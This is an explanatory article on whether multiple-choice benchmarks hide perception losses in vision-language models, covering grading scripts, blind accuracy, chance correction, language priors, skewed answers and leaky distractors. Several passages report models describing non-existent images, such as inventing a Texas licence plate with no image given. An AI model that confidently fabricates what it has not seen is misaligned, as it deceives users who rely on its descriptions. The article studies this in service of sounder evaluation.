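# Do multiple-choice benchmarks hide lost vision in multimodal models?

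## What does it mean for a multiple-choice test to hide a loss of vision?

A vision-language model, often called a multimodal model, is an AI system that takes images or video together with text and produces text. It can caption a photograph, read a receipt or answer a question about a film clip. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most of these questions are multiple-choice, meaning the model receives a picture, a question and a short list of possible answers, and has to pick one. Its accuracy is the share of questions it gets right.

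A model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the picture well. The wording may reveal the answer, general knowledge may supply it, or a blurred impression of the scene may be enough. So when engineers shrink a model to save computing power, for example, its perception can get worse while its accuracy barely changes. Masking is a real loss of perception that causes little or no drop in the benchmark score.

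### From pixels to an answer

Most current models consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations*). The common version of the encoder, which Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*, cuts the image into small squares of, say, 16 by 16 pixels and turns each square into a vector, a list of numbers. It then mixes information between the vectors, so that each one also carries some information about its surroundings. These vectors are the visual tokens. The projector, a much smaller network, converts them into the format the language model uses for words. The language model processes the visual tokens and the question as one sequence and generates its answer piece by piece. Some models instead have extra layers inside the language model that bring in the visual information, but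 Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues (2024) found in *Building and better understanding vision-language models* that most had moved to the single sequence.

The parts differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) used a projector of 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to connect an encoder of 400 million to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion. They trained only the projector. The encoder and projector together hold less than a thousandth of the system's parameters, and the rest had learned from text alone.

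The small part nevertheless does much of the visual processing. A simple classifier that used only the projector's output could already distinguish patches showing an object from patches showing background, and all 78 layers of the language model barely improved its performance. A detail that never reaches the visual tokens is therefore hard to recover later. As Laurençon and colleagues point out, the encoder processes the picture without reference to the question, so it can drop the detail needed to answer it. The language model may also receive the detail but not use it, or use it but fail to produce an answer that the grader accepts. This last failure lowers the score even though the model saw the detail.

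### How graders score the answer

A multiple-choice prompt usually contains the question, lettered options, and an instruction to reply with one letter. A script compares the reply with the answer key. Some evaluators instead use the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability.

A model's multiple-choice score can depend heavily on the scoring script and the layout of the options. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, scored the same replies to QBench-Video, a video-quality benchmark, with two scripts. The benchmark's own script gave 17.3% and a more lenient one gave 50.8%, because the model had put its letter in brackets in 562 of 868 cases and the official script did not accept brackets. Rosenthal and colleagues changed only the option labels and the punctuation around them, and one model's accuracy on the benchmark A-OKVQA shifted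 by nearly 50 points. Comparing a model before and after a change therefore requires keeping the script and layout the same.

Plain accuracy gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) notes that this scoring does not distinguish a lucky guess from understanding. School examiners have long addressed this problem with negative marking, which deducts 1/(n − 1) of a point for a wrong answer among n options. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and random guessing earns zero on average. Informed guesses still earn points on average, though, and they matter most for masking lost vision.

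A yes/no question is a multiple-choice question with two options. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in the picture. Its graders report accuracy, precision (how many of the "yes" answers are right), recall (how many of the objects present get a "yes"), F1, which combines precision and recall, and the share of "yes" answers. The figures beyond accuracy are needed because a model that always answers "yes" gets 50% accuracy and perfect recall on a balanced set. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) describes the hardest version of POPE as asking about absent objects that usually appear with the ones in the picture, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen that has none.

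Open-ended questions offer no answer options, but they are harder to grade. In *VQA*, the paper that established visual question answering as a standard task, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) collected ten human answers per question. A reply earned full marks if at least three people had typed it, and partial marks if only one or two had. This method penalizes correct answers in unexpected words. Many evaluators now use a second language model to judge whether the reply matches the reference answer, but the score then depends partly on which model is the judge. Piercy and colleagues found that swapping one judge for another changed the measured accuracy of identical replies by up to 11.9 points.

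In box-drawing tasks, the model has to mark where something is. The grader computes intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the model's box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The usual pass mark of 0.5 is generous. A box of the right size that is off by a third of its width to one side scores 0.5, while to score 0.9 it can be off by only about a twentieth. *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve* (2026) points out that a change to a model can raise accuracy at one pass mark and lower it at another, so even a test of location can miss a loss of precision if the pass mark is low.

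### Words, glimpses and losses

There are two ways a model can answer correctly without seeing the picture in detail. One is by using the language prior, which is what the model expects the answer to be from the words alone. *Benchmark Designers Should “Train on the Test Set”* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how tall the refrigerator in a picture is. Most refrigerators are 150 to 180 centimetres tall, so a model can do well without measuring anything. This knowledge is sound, but Brown and colleagues still count it as a shortcut because it makes the picture unnecessary in a test that is supposed to be about the picture.

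The other is the coarse cue, meaning low-detail visual information, such as the type of scene, that is enough for an answer. In the 2015 experiments, Agrawal and colleagues fed their network a single summary vector for each image. The vector helped with questions such as "what sport", which can be answered by recognizing a tennis court. It did not help with "how many" questions, where accuracy was 43.78% from the question alone and 40.33% with the image added.

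The standard check is to run the benchmark without the images, and the resulting score is called blind accuracy. This detects answers based on language priors but not those based on coarse visual cues, because withholding the image removes those cues along with the detail. On Q-Bench-Video, for example, *Video-Index* (2026) reports accuracy of 48.1% with no frames, 63.2% with a single frame and 72.6% with 32 frames.

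Neither shortcut amounts to a loss. A model that has always counted badly has a low level of perception, and even a good test, given once, can measure only that level. Establishing a loss requires testing the same model before and after a change, on the same questions in the same format, with some measure of perception other than the score under suspicion. Lee and colleagues ran half of such a comparison when they degraded the images in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions. Severe noise lowered their model's score by 21.42 points, while moderate changes to noise, brightness and saturation caused no clear overall drop. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model still saw what it needed after the moderate changes, or saw less and answered correctly anyway.

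Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with sight. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions resembling those in VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding. Its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the video and from 25.9% to 44.7% without it, so the advantage from seeing the video grew by only 1.6 points.

### The arithmetic of masking

A calculation with invented numbers, purely as an illustration, shows how much guessing can hide. Suppose a model answers a share s of the items by sight, always correctly, and guesses the rest, getting a fraction g of them right. Its accuracy is

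A = s + (1 − s)g

If s falls while g stays the same, accuracy falls by the drop in s multiplied by (1 − g). Suppose s falls from 0.80 to 0.60, so the model loses the ability to see 20 of every 100 items.

| How well the model guesses | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.05, as with an open question | 0.81 | 0.62 | 19 |
| g = 0.25, random choice among four options | 0.85 | 0.70 | 15 |
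| g = 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 10 |
| g = 0.50 on the old unseen items, 0.90 on the newly lost ones | 0.90 | 0.88 | 2 |

Random guessing hides at most half of the loss on average, because g is only 0.5 even for a two-option question. The last row exceeds that limit because the lost items are not a random sample. The model can still guess them correctly nine times in ten, so it loses the visual information for 20 items but gets only 2 more wrong. Near-total masking therefore depends on which items are lost as well as on the number of options. This could plausibly happen in practice if a model loses fine detail but still sees the general scene, because it will keep correctly answering the items that require only the scene.

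The drop in accuracy can also be larger. If the lost items have tempting wrong answers, like POPE's missing refrigerator, the model may guess only one in five correctly, and accuracy then falls by 16 points. The value of g can also change. If g rises from 0.50 to 0.75 while s falls from 0.80 to 0.60, accuracy stays at exactly 0.90. The VSI-Bench experiment shows that training can raise blind accuracy by roughly that much.

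The term g combines two separate explanations for a steady score. One is the answer format, since a list of options sets a minimum success rate for guessing. The other is that some questions never needed detailed sight and would be easy to guess in any format. A third explanation applies to scores that do fall: trouble producing an answer lowers A without changing s. The formula also wrongly assumes that sight never misleads. On a BLINK task that asks the model to compare how reflective two surfaces are, Lee and colleagues found accuracy 14.1 points lower with the image than without it.

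### Correcting for chance

Solving the formula for s gives s = (A − g)/(1 − g). With g set to 1/K for a question with K options, this is the chance-adjusted accuracy that *MuseBench* (2026) reports, where random guessing averages zero and a perfect score is one. It is a good estimate of how much a model sees only if the model guesses at random on unseen items. For example, an accuracy of 0.90 on four-option questions converts to 0.87, but if the model guesses right on half of the unseen items, the share it sees is 0.80.

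Chance matters just as much when researchers ask how far a score depends on the image. A useful measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that the model keeps when the image is gone:

(blind − chance)/(full − chance)

On the six BLINK tasks that use one image each, the GLM-5.2 system of Lee and colleagues scored 50.9% with the image and 41.7% without it. Chance on those tasks is 41.9%, so the system did no better than guessing without the image. Dividing 41.7 by 50.9 still suggests that it kept 82% of its performance, whereas subtracting chance from both scores before dividing gives about zero. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the uncorrected ratio, so its figures are not comparable with corrected ones. On the six video benchmarks of Piercy and colleagues, the correction lowers the average ratio from 51% to 29%.

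"Chance" commonly means either the score from picking answers at random or the score from always giving the most frequent answer, which is often higher. *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) reports both. The measure also breaks down when the model's score with visual input is close to chance. Brown and colleagues put frequency-based chance on VSI-Bench at 34.0%. Their untrained model scored 25.9% without visual input and 36.7% with it, so the formula gives a meaningless −3.

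Even when the share is well-behaved, a high value shows only that the model could have got many items right without the picture. The model may still have used the picture, and its perception may never have declined. The share measures how much language priors could mask a loss of vision.

### Language priors without answer options

The options are not the whole problem, since early work on visual question answering found strong language priors in open-ended questions too. The 2015 dataset included the same questions in two formats, open-ended and with 18 options. On the open-ended version, the best network of Agrawal and colleagues scored 57.75% and a question-only network scored 50.39%. With options, they scored 62.70% and 55.88%. The options raised both scores by about five points, and the image contributed roughly seven points in both formats.

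*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot et al., 2016) traced where the priors came from. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without reading the rest of the question scored 87%. This was partly because people wrote the questions while looking at the image, so they rarely asked about a clock tower, for example, unless the image contained one.

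To counter these priors, the researchers paired the images. For each question, workers looked through 24 similar pictures for one in which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They found none for 22% of the questions. Pairing weakened the priors but did not remove them. When networks trained on the old data were tested on the new pairs, the strongest network's score fell from 60.36% to 54.22%, and the question-only network's fell from 48.21% to 41.40%.

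A year later, *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) went further by rearranging the data so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. For example, the usual colour might be white in training but black in the test. The score of a question-only network fell from 48.23% to 20.16%, and that of SAN, a widely used network with access to the images, fell from 55.86% to 26.88%. The images came from the same pool as before, so the most likely cause is that the networks' prior about common answers, which had helped on the old test, now led to wrong answers. Neither study recorded a loss of vision in the strict sense, because the new tests exposed a reliance on words that these networks had had from the start.

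The networks of that period answered "open" questions by choosing among the 1,000 or so most frequent answers in the training data, which amounts to a very long multiple-choice list that the question-writer never sees. Today's models write their answers freely, and showing them options does seem to raise blind accuracy beyond what the prior alone gives. In *ReXSonoVQA* (2026), a benchmark of ultrasound videos, blind accuracy was much lower on free-response questions than on multiple-choice ones.

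## How do models answer image questions without the image?

Several leading models of late 2025 kept most of their benchmark accuracy when researchers removed the images. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5-Pro and Gemini 3-Pro on six benchmarks. Three cover general subjects and video (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and three cover medicine and biology (VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA). Each model answered the questions once with the images and once without them. The researchers used the same instructions both times and did not tell the models that images were missing. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. On individual benchmarks they kept 60 to 99%, with the medical benchmarks near the top of that range.

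The models mostly answered as if they had been given an image, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. On 200 open-ended questions with no images attached, the models described a non-existent image in more than 60% of cases on average. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models did so in 90 to 100% of cases. For example, when asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro gave one and said the plate was from Texas.

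The 70 to 80% ratio is not corrected for chance. Asadi and colleagues also give the number of questions that three of the models got right without images, which is enough to correct the ratio with the formula from the previous section. *MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) puts random guessing at 22% on its test about microscope images. MedXpertQA-MM has five options per question, so chance there is 20%.

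| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Plain ratio | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 55% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 55% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 22% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
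| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

The correction removes between 11 and 25 points. Two of the models could still get about half or more of their above-chance accuracy from the text. Gemini-3-Pro, the most accurate of the three with images, depended on the text least. Its results also seem to contradict the paper's claim that blind accuracy exceeded the gain from the images in every case, since its gain from the images was larger than its blind accuracy on both benchmarks.

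Blind accuracy also depends on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues retested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks, again without images, but added a note saying that the image was missing and that the model should take its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without the note in 23 subject categories, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model behaving as though it had an image uses hidden patterns in the questions, and that asking it to guess stops this. They have no direct evidence that it does, and the note also asked the model to write down its reasons, so the request to guess was not the only change. Whatever the cause, benchmark designers who screen out text-answerable questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

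Models can do even better without images when they are trained to exploit the text. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters and no vision encoder, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, this model beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so the test questions are unlikely to have been in its original training data. It more likely learned regularities in the text that the training and test questions share. The radiologists had not practised on 100,000 such questions, so the result doesn't measure anyone's skill with X-rays, but it shows that a model with no visual ability can outscore radiologists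 on this test.

### The benchmark and the answer format

Text alone helps models far less on other benchmarks. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled 960 questions from ten benchmarks, many of which test fine detail, spatial relations or the choice between two similar captions. They reduced each question to the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer. The 20 models they tested scored 57 to 94% with the images and 49 to 60% without them. Chance is 50%, so no model scored more than 10 points above chance without the images.

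The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap. Most MedXpertQA-MM questions are about diagnosis and treatment, where the written case can supply much of the evidence, whereas the text of a question about the position of a cup supplies none. Some of the models Kang and colleagues tested are small or old. Cutting the options to two also removes clues that a model could find by comparing four or five.

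Answer format also matters, although its effect is hard to separate from that of subject matter. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave five models 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks and counted the questions that at least one model answered correctly without the image. The share was 61.0% for multiple-choice questions, 86.2% for yes/no questions and 17.5% for other open-ended questions.

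The multiple-choice figure looks damning until one allows for five attempts. If five models guess at random on a four-option question, the probability that at least one is right is

1 − (3/4)⁵ ≈ 0.76

Random guessing would give 69.9% on the actual mix of questions, which had between two and ten options, and 96.9% on the yes/no questions. Both observed figures are lower. The 17.5% for free-text answers is more informative, because random guesses at free-text answers are rarely correct.

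The multiple-choice count probably also understates what the models could do. GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 79% of the questions without images, and a cap on reply length cut other answers short. On MMMU-Pro, the five models averaged 6% without the images and only 10% with them, while the frontier models that Asadi and colleagues tested scored 68 to 81% with them. A fault in the set-up seems a better explanation for the 10% score than poor vision.

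Average accuracy on each benchmark avoids the problem of five attempts. The figures below cover six of the ten benchmarks, and the accuracies count only questions that a model replied to both with and without the image.

| Benchmark | Format | Replies admitting that the image was missing | Accuracy without images | Accuracy with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Multiple choice | 3% | 41% | 43% |
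| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Multiple choice | 0% | 57% | 60% |
| ReXVQA (chest X-rays) | Multiple choice | 13% | 61% | 74% |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | Open-ended | 23% | 34% | 88% |
| DocVQA (documents) | Almost all open-ended | 43% | 12% | 89% |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | Almost all open-ended | 49% | 9% | 84% |

The multiple-choice benchmarks are about medicine and biology and the open-ended ones are about reading printed text, so this result doesn't prove that the multiple-choice format is responsible. Ahmed and colleagues found that the models' readiness to answer without the image was correlated with a smaller benefit from the image across the whole collection, but hardly at all within either format. In 2015, Agrawal and colleagues put the same questions in both formats and found that options raised the question-only score by about five points. That is a fairer estimate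 of the effect of format, though it comes from much weaker models and lists of 18 options.

### World knowledge

General knowledge is the most obvious source of correct answers without the image. If larger language models do better than smaller ones when neither sees the images, they are probably drawing on what they learned from text. Brown and colleagues tested this with LLaVA-OneVision, a family of multimodal models in several sizes. For each benchmark, they compared the gain from using a larger language model with the gain from enabling vision.

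On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, the larger language model helped more than the images did. On Video-MME, the two gains were about equal. VSI-Bench asks about distances, sizes and positions in particular filmed rooms, which a model can't learn from text. On that benchmark, a larger language model barely improved blind accuracy, while vision helped a good deal.

Ahmed and colleagues' open-ended results fit this pattern. Infographics often present public facts, and at least one of the five models answered 33% of the infographic questions correctly without the picture. For scanned documents, whose contents are usually private or obscure, the share was 8%. Both benchmarks consist almost entirely of open-ended questions, so answer options cannot explain the difference.

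Questions that models can answer from knowledge alone are hard to filter out of a benchmark. MMMU-Pro is a revision of MMMU that leaves out questions text-only models could solve, yet GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of its 1,730 questions correctly without the images. Filtering with one generation of models doesn't remove questions that only later models know enough to answer.

### Skewed answers

VSI-Bench questions are hard to answer from general knowledge, but the benchmark's makers generated them from templates, and some answers come up far more often than others. Brown and colleagues found that more than half of the counting questions have an answer of three or less, so a model that always replies "2" scores well. In questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, "clock" comes fourth in all 50 correct answers that include it, and "ceiling light" comes first in over 80% of the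 answers that include it. The room sizes cluster around 17 square metres.

CV-Bench, a test built from photographs, has similar patterns. In its questions about which object is closer to the camera, "keyboard" and "clothes" are correct every time they are an option.

These patterns all raise the benchmark score. Some reflect the real world, where ceiling lights tend to come into view early and rooms have typical sizes. Others are accidents of how the scenes were sampled.

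An ordinary blind test finds only the patterns that a model already knows. Brown and colleagues therefore designed the Test-set Stress-Test, which trains a model on the text of the benchmark itself:

1. Remove the images or videos and keep the questions, options and correct answers.
2. Divide the questions at random into k equal parts, usually five.
3. Fine-tune a language model on all parts but one, then have it answer the questions in the part left out.
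4. Repeat until each part has been left out once.

Every question thus gets an answer from a model trained on the other questions but not on that one. The overall accuracy estimates how much of the benchmark a model can solve from text. The procedure also gives each question a bias score, the model's confidence in the correct answer. Brown and colleagues later use these scores to prune VSI-Bench.

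The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, fine-tuned by training a small set of added parameters. It took about 20 minutes per benchmark on four graphics processors.

| Benchmark | Gain in points | Blind accuracy before training | Blind accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 33.3 | 40.1% | 73.4% |
| VSI-Bench | 31.4 | 25.0% | 56.4% |
| MMMU | 8.6 | 34.9% | 43.5% |
| Video-MME | 6.4 | 35.3% | 41.7% |

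The model's scores rose most on CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, the two benchmarks built from templates. Always giving the most frequent answer would score only 43.1% on CV-Bench and 34.0% on VSI-Bench, so the model had learned finer patterns than which answer is most common. The questions in MMMU and Video-MME, which people or language models wrote individually, have less in common with one another but were still a little predictable.

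On VSI-Bench, the text-only model in the stress test scored within a point of the video model from the previous section, which scored 57.1% with the videos after training on 10,000 similar questions. The two experiments used different models and training data, so the near-tie may be partly luck. Still, anyone who saw only the video model's score could not tell that text alone could produce nearly the same number.

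To find out which patterns were responsible, Brown and colleagues repeated the test with a random forest, a set of decision trees that they trained on features such as keywords, question length and object type. It scored 75.5% on CV-Bench and 43.5% on VSI-Bench. For the VSI-Bench questions about object size, its predictions depended almost entirely on the average size of that type of object, as in their refrigerator example.

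The stress test measures what a model could learn from the text of a benchmark. A model that has never trained on similar questions may have learned none of it. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, began at 25.0% on VSI-Bench, below the score from always giving the most frequent answer. But developers train on data made by the same procedures as popular benchmarks, often for legitimate reasons, and the model can then learn the shortcuts without anyone intending it.

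### Options that give the answer away

A model can also answer a multiple-choice question without the image by comparing the options with one another. How well this works depends on the quality of the distractors, or wrong options. Writing good distractors is slow, and many benchmark makers now leave it to a language model.

To build MicroVQA, Burgess and colleagues recruited 12 biologists, who spent 30 to 40 minutes on each question and wrote a detailed answer to it. The researchers then followed the standard method and had a language model turn each question and answer into a multiple-choice item. GPT-4o answered 93% of these first drafts correctly without the images, although most of the questions clearly required looking at one. Its written reasoning showed that it used general biology to rule out many distractors, and that others were vague compared with the correct answer, which an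 expert had worded precisely.

Burgess and colleagues rewrote the items in two stages. They first edited them to follow the rules for medical board exams, using 50 items they had converted by hand as examples. Many were still easy to solve from the text, so the second stage used a loop called RefineBot. One language model answers the question and describes the strategy it used. Another rewrites the question and the distractors to defeat that strategy, and a check ensures that the meaning stays the same. For example, one question about processes inside a virus had a distractor naming a process on the surface, which anyone could eliminate without the picture. The rewriter can replace it with a process that occurs inside. The loop continues until the first model gets the question wrong, the rewrite fails the check or the attempts run out. The biologist who wrote the question then reviews the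 result.

The second stage reduced GPT-4o's accuracy with the images from 79.7% to 46.8%, and that of o1, which was not used in the rewriting, from 81.6% to 52.8%. Human biologists scored 50.3%. These drops show that the questions became harder, but not that answering them depends more on the image. A model may score lower because it lost a shortcut or because the biology became more difficult. The blind scores in the first table of this section are better evidence. The rewriting removed most of the 93% accuracy, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro still answered about 44% of the finished questions correctly without the images, twice the chance level.

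Readers can spot poor distractors, but in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) found clues that they could not see by reading the questions. Each question, written at the self-driving car company Zoox, was about what a particular road user does in a ten-second clip seen from above, such as turning or changing lane. Gemini 2.5 turned the known manoeuvre into a sentence and then wrote three wrong alternatives. The researchers checked that the correct answer was equally common in every position, and they found no giveaways such as unusual length or jargon in the sample they read.

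Ordinary blind tests suggested a small problem. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1%, about 13 points above chance, and Qwen2-VL-7B scored 29.6%. Models from the family that wrote the options did best, possibly because they favour the same phrasing.

Fine-tuning exposed a much bigger shortcut, in which the model learned to recognize the style of a correct answer. After training on these questions, the small model Qwen2-VL-2B scored 93.8% with the videos. With the videos blanked out, it still scored 91.9% on the questions that did not offer "not visible" as an option, which is 66.9 points above chance. When "not visible" was an option, and the sensible choice for a blank video, the model still picked the correct manoeuvre 64.7% of the time.

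Kulgod and colleagues then changed only the source of the wrong answers. Instead of asking a language model to write them, they took the correct answers to other clips that showed different manoeuvres and edited them to refer to the right road user. Every option had now originally been written as a correct answer, so style no longer distinguished right from wrong. After the same training, accuracy with blank videos was 27.9%, or 2.9 points above chance. When "not visible" was an option, the model now chose it almost every time.

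Accuracy with the videos also fell, from 93.8% to 75.7%. Retraining the visual parts of the model, which the researchers had kept fixed until then, raised it to 88.1%. The model could score over 90% on the old questions without learning to see the clips, so those questions did little to train its vision. The study covers only one small model and one task. Gemini's wording may also have been more repetitive than it would be elsewhere, because the company's bird's-eye videos are unusual material for it. The method requires a dataset in which the right answer to one item is definitely wrong for another, which is true of driving manoeuvres but not of most questions about biology.

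### Answering without the question

*Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues, 2025) tests models without the original question as well as without the original image. It runs 23 benchmarks under four conditions: nothing changed, the image swapped for one from another item, the question swapped for one from another item, and both swapped. The last condition gives the random baseline. The study swaps inputs instead of blanking them because a blank image or an empty question is unlike anything in a model's training and might cause odd behaviour. Its answers are the majority vote of three Cambrian-1 models with 8, 13 and 34 billion parameters.

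| Benchmark | What stayed correct | Points above random |
|---|---|---|
| AI2D (school science diagrams) | Question | 30.4 |
| GQA (everyday scenes) | Question | 26 |
| TextVQA | Question | 20.0 |
| ScienceQA | Question | 17.5 |
| MMMU | Question | 11.4 |
| MMBench (general abilities) | Image | 41 |
| Q-Bench (image quality) | Image | 11.4 |
| MMStar (general, vision-focused) | Image | 9.9 |
| MMVP (fine visual differences) | Image | 8.4 |
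| MMMU-Pro | Image | 1.2 |

Models are known to gain accuracy from the question alone. In one example, a model correctly answers a question about the layers of the Earth when given a diagram of a brain. On ScienceQA questions for the last three years of school, most of the accuracy comes from the text.

The gains from the image alone are more surprising. On MMBench, the models scored 41 points above random even when the question was taken from a different item. This can happen when only one option matches the picture. If a photograph shows a dog on a beach and the distractors mention a kitchen, a violin and a train, a model hardly needs the question. Madaan and colleagues argue that designers often introduced this shortcut while trying to remove textual clues. That seems fair for MMBench, but the 1.2-point gain on MMMU-Pro is too small to support the argument.

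An ordinary blind test removes the image, so it cannot detect this shortcut, which relies on a coarse visual cue. A model with damaged vision could still use the shortcut, because it often requires only enough vision to tell a beach from a kitchen.

Only a few benchmarks, including POPE and MME, required both the image and the question. These two pair yes/no questions about the same image so that one answer is "yes" and the other is "no". A model that relies only on the image or only on the wording tends to get one question in each pair right, for a score of 50%.

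The exact numbers depend on the models. On AI2D, each model scored below random with the wrong image, but their majority vote scored well above it. A wrong image can also mislead a model that would have guessed correctly with none, so swapping images may understate how well models can do from the text alone. Scores also vary within a benchmark. On questions from the COCO photo collection, the models scored little above chance overall without the right image, but did well on those about relative location. The Cambrian-1 models date from 2024, but larger versions relied on these shortcuts more on MMMU and MMBench, so newer models probably still have the problem.

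### Leaked test questions

A model may also have seen the answers during training. Most benchmarks are public, and companies train their models on text from the public web. Asadi and colleagues found that, without images, Gemini-3-Pro scored higher on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM when the prompt named the benchmark. They take this as a sign that the model has learned these datasets' typical patterns and perhaps some of the test questions.

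The evidence that models saw the questions in training is thin. A model could also use a benchmark's name to work out what sort of question to expect, without having seen any of the questions. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare blind accuracy on published questions with blind accuracy on unpublished ones written in the same way. If questions leaked, accuracy should be higher on the published set, whereas knowledge, skewed answers and weak distractors would help equally on both. Asadi and colleagues recommend private or regularly updated benchmarks partly for this reason. The chest X-ray model and the driving questions show that a model can do very well from text without having seen the test.

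### Blind accuracy and the use of the image

A model that can answer questions without the image may still use the image when it has one. GPT-5.1 scored 43.8% on MicroVQA without the images and 61.5% with them, so the images raised its score by about 18 points. It could have worked out its other correct answers from the image, the text or both, so the share of questions that it used the image to answer could be anywhere from roughly 18% to 61.5%.

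There is a theoretical reason to suspect that models do sometimes skip the image. Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues show that, by this measure, the best possible model that ignores the image falls short of the best possible model that uses it by exactly

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

Here H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty given both the question and the image V. The difference is the information that the image adds. In the 2015 data, the answer to questions beginning "Do you see a" was "yes" 87% of the time. For these questions, an image adds at most 0.56 bits per question, compared with 1 bit if "yes" and "no" were equally common. Training therefore penalizes a model less for ignoring the image when the answers are more predictable.

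This comparison uses two ideal models, and real models fall somewhere in between. Ahmed and colleagues also note that ordinary training never includes questions with a missing or unrelated image. Training therefore doesn't determine how a model answers such questions, which is a reason not to treat those answers as a guide to how it behaves with the right image.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, studied the models' internal activity instead. They labelled a reply as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and as not mirage-like if, without the image, the model said it could not answer. They reworded each question four times to collect pairs of replies about the same image with opposite labels. They trained simple classifiers to predict the label from the model's internal activity while the image was present.

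For two open models, classifiers that read the main stream of activity between layers were right 57 to 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Classifiers that compared the activity with and without the image did much better, up to 97%, but their task was easier because the labels also come from comparing the two runs. The labels are the weak point for both kinds of classifier, because a model that gives the same answer both times may have ignored the image, or may have used it and reached the same answer.

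Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that blind answers have two origins. In some cases the model relies on the text, and in others it forms something like an internal picture suggested by the question and answers from that. As part of their evidence, they measured how much a question's text raises the probability of the correct answer compared with the bare prompt "What is the answer?". For one of the models, the text raised that probability on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA but lowered it on the X-ray and scan questions of VQA-RAD, where mirage-like replies were still common. They present this explanation as a hypothesis that needs a causal test. If it is right, removing the clues from a benchmark's text would not prevent the second kind of blind answer.

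## How much of the picture does a correct answer need?

Researchers separate coarse cues from fine detail by removing only part of the image and checking which questions models still answer correctly. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking* with seven open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their main test used 300 questions from POPE, a yes/no object test, and "yes" was the right answer to about half of them.

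They first deleted visual tokens at random, just before the tokens reached the language model. Engineers also drop tokens, usually more selectively, to make models cheaper to run. With 75% of the tokens gone, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by only about 3%, or roughly nine questions. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B showed no steady decline, and both scored slightly higher with a quarter of the tokens removed than with none removed.

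This experiment removes less of the picture than it seems to, because the encoder has already mixed information between the tokens. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, and in their other experiments they altered the photographs directly.

### Black areas and noise

Lan and colleagues covered half or three quarters of each photograph in black, or blended it with random noise:

altered image = (1 − p) × original + p × noise

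Here p is 0.5 or 0.75. They also ran A-OKVQA, which has four-option questions about everyday scenes, and MME, a yes/no test of many abilities. Some of the models can't run without an image, so the "no image" condition used a completely black one. The table gives average accuracy across the seven models.

| Benchmark (chance) | Original | Half black | Three quarters black | 50% noise | 75% noise | All black |
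|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (50%) | 96% | 87% | 78% | 89% | 67% | 51% |
| A-OKVQA (25%) | 85% | 75% | 68% | 74% | 68% | 46% |
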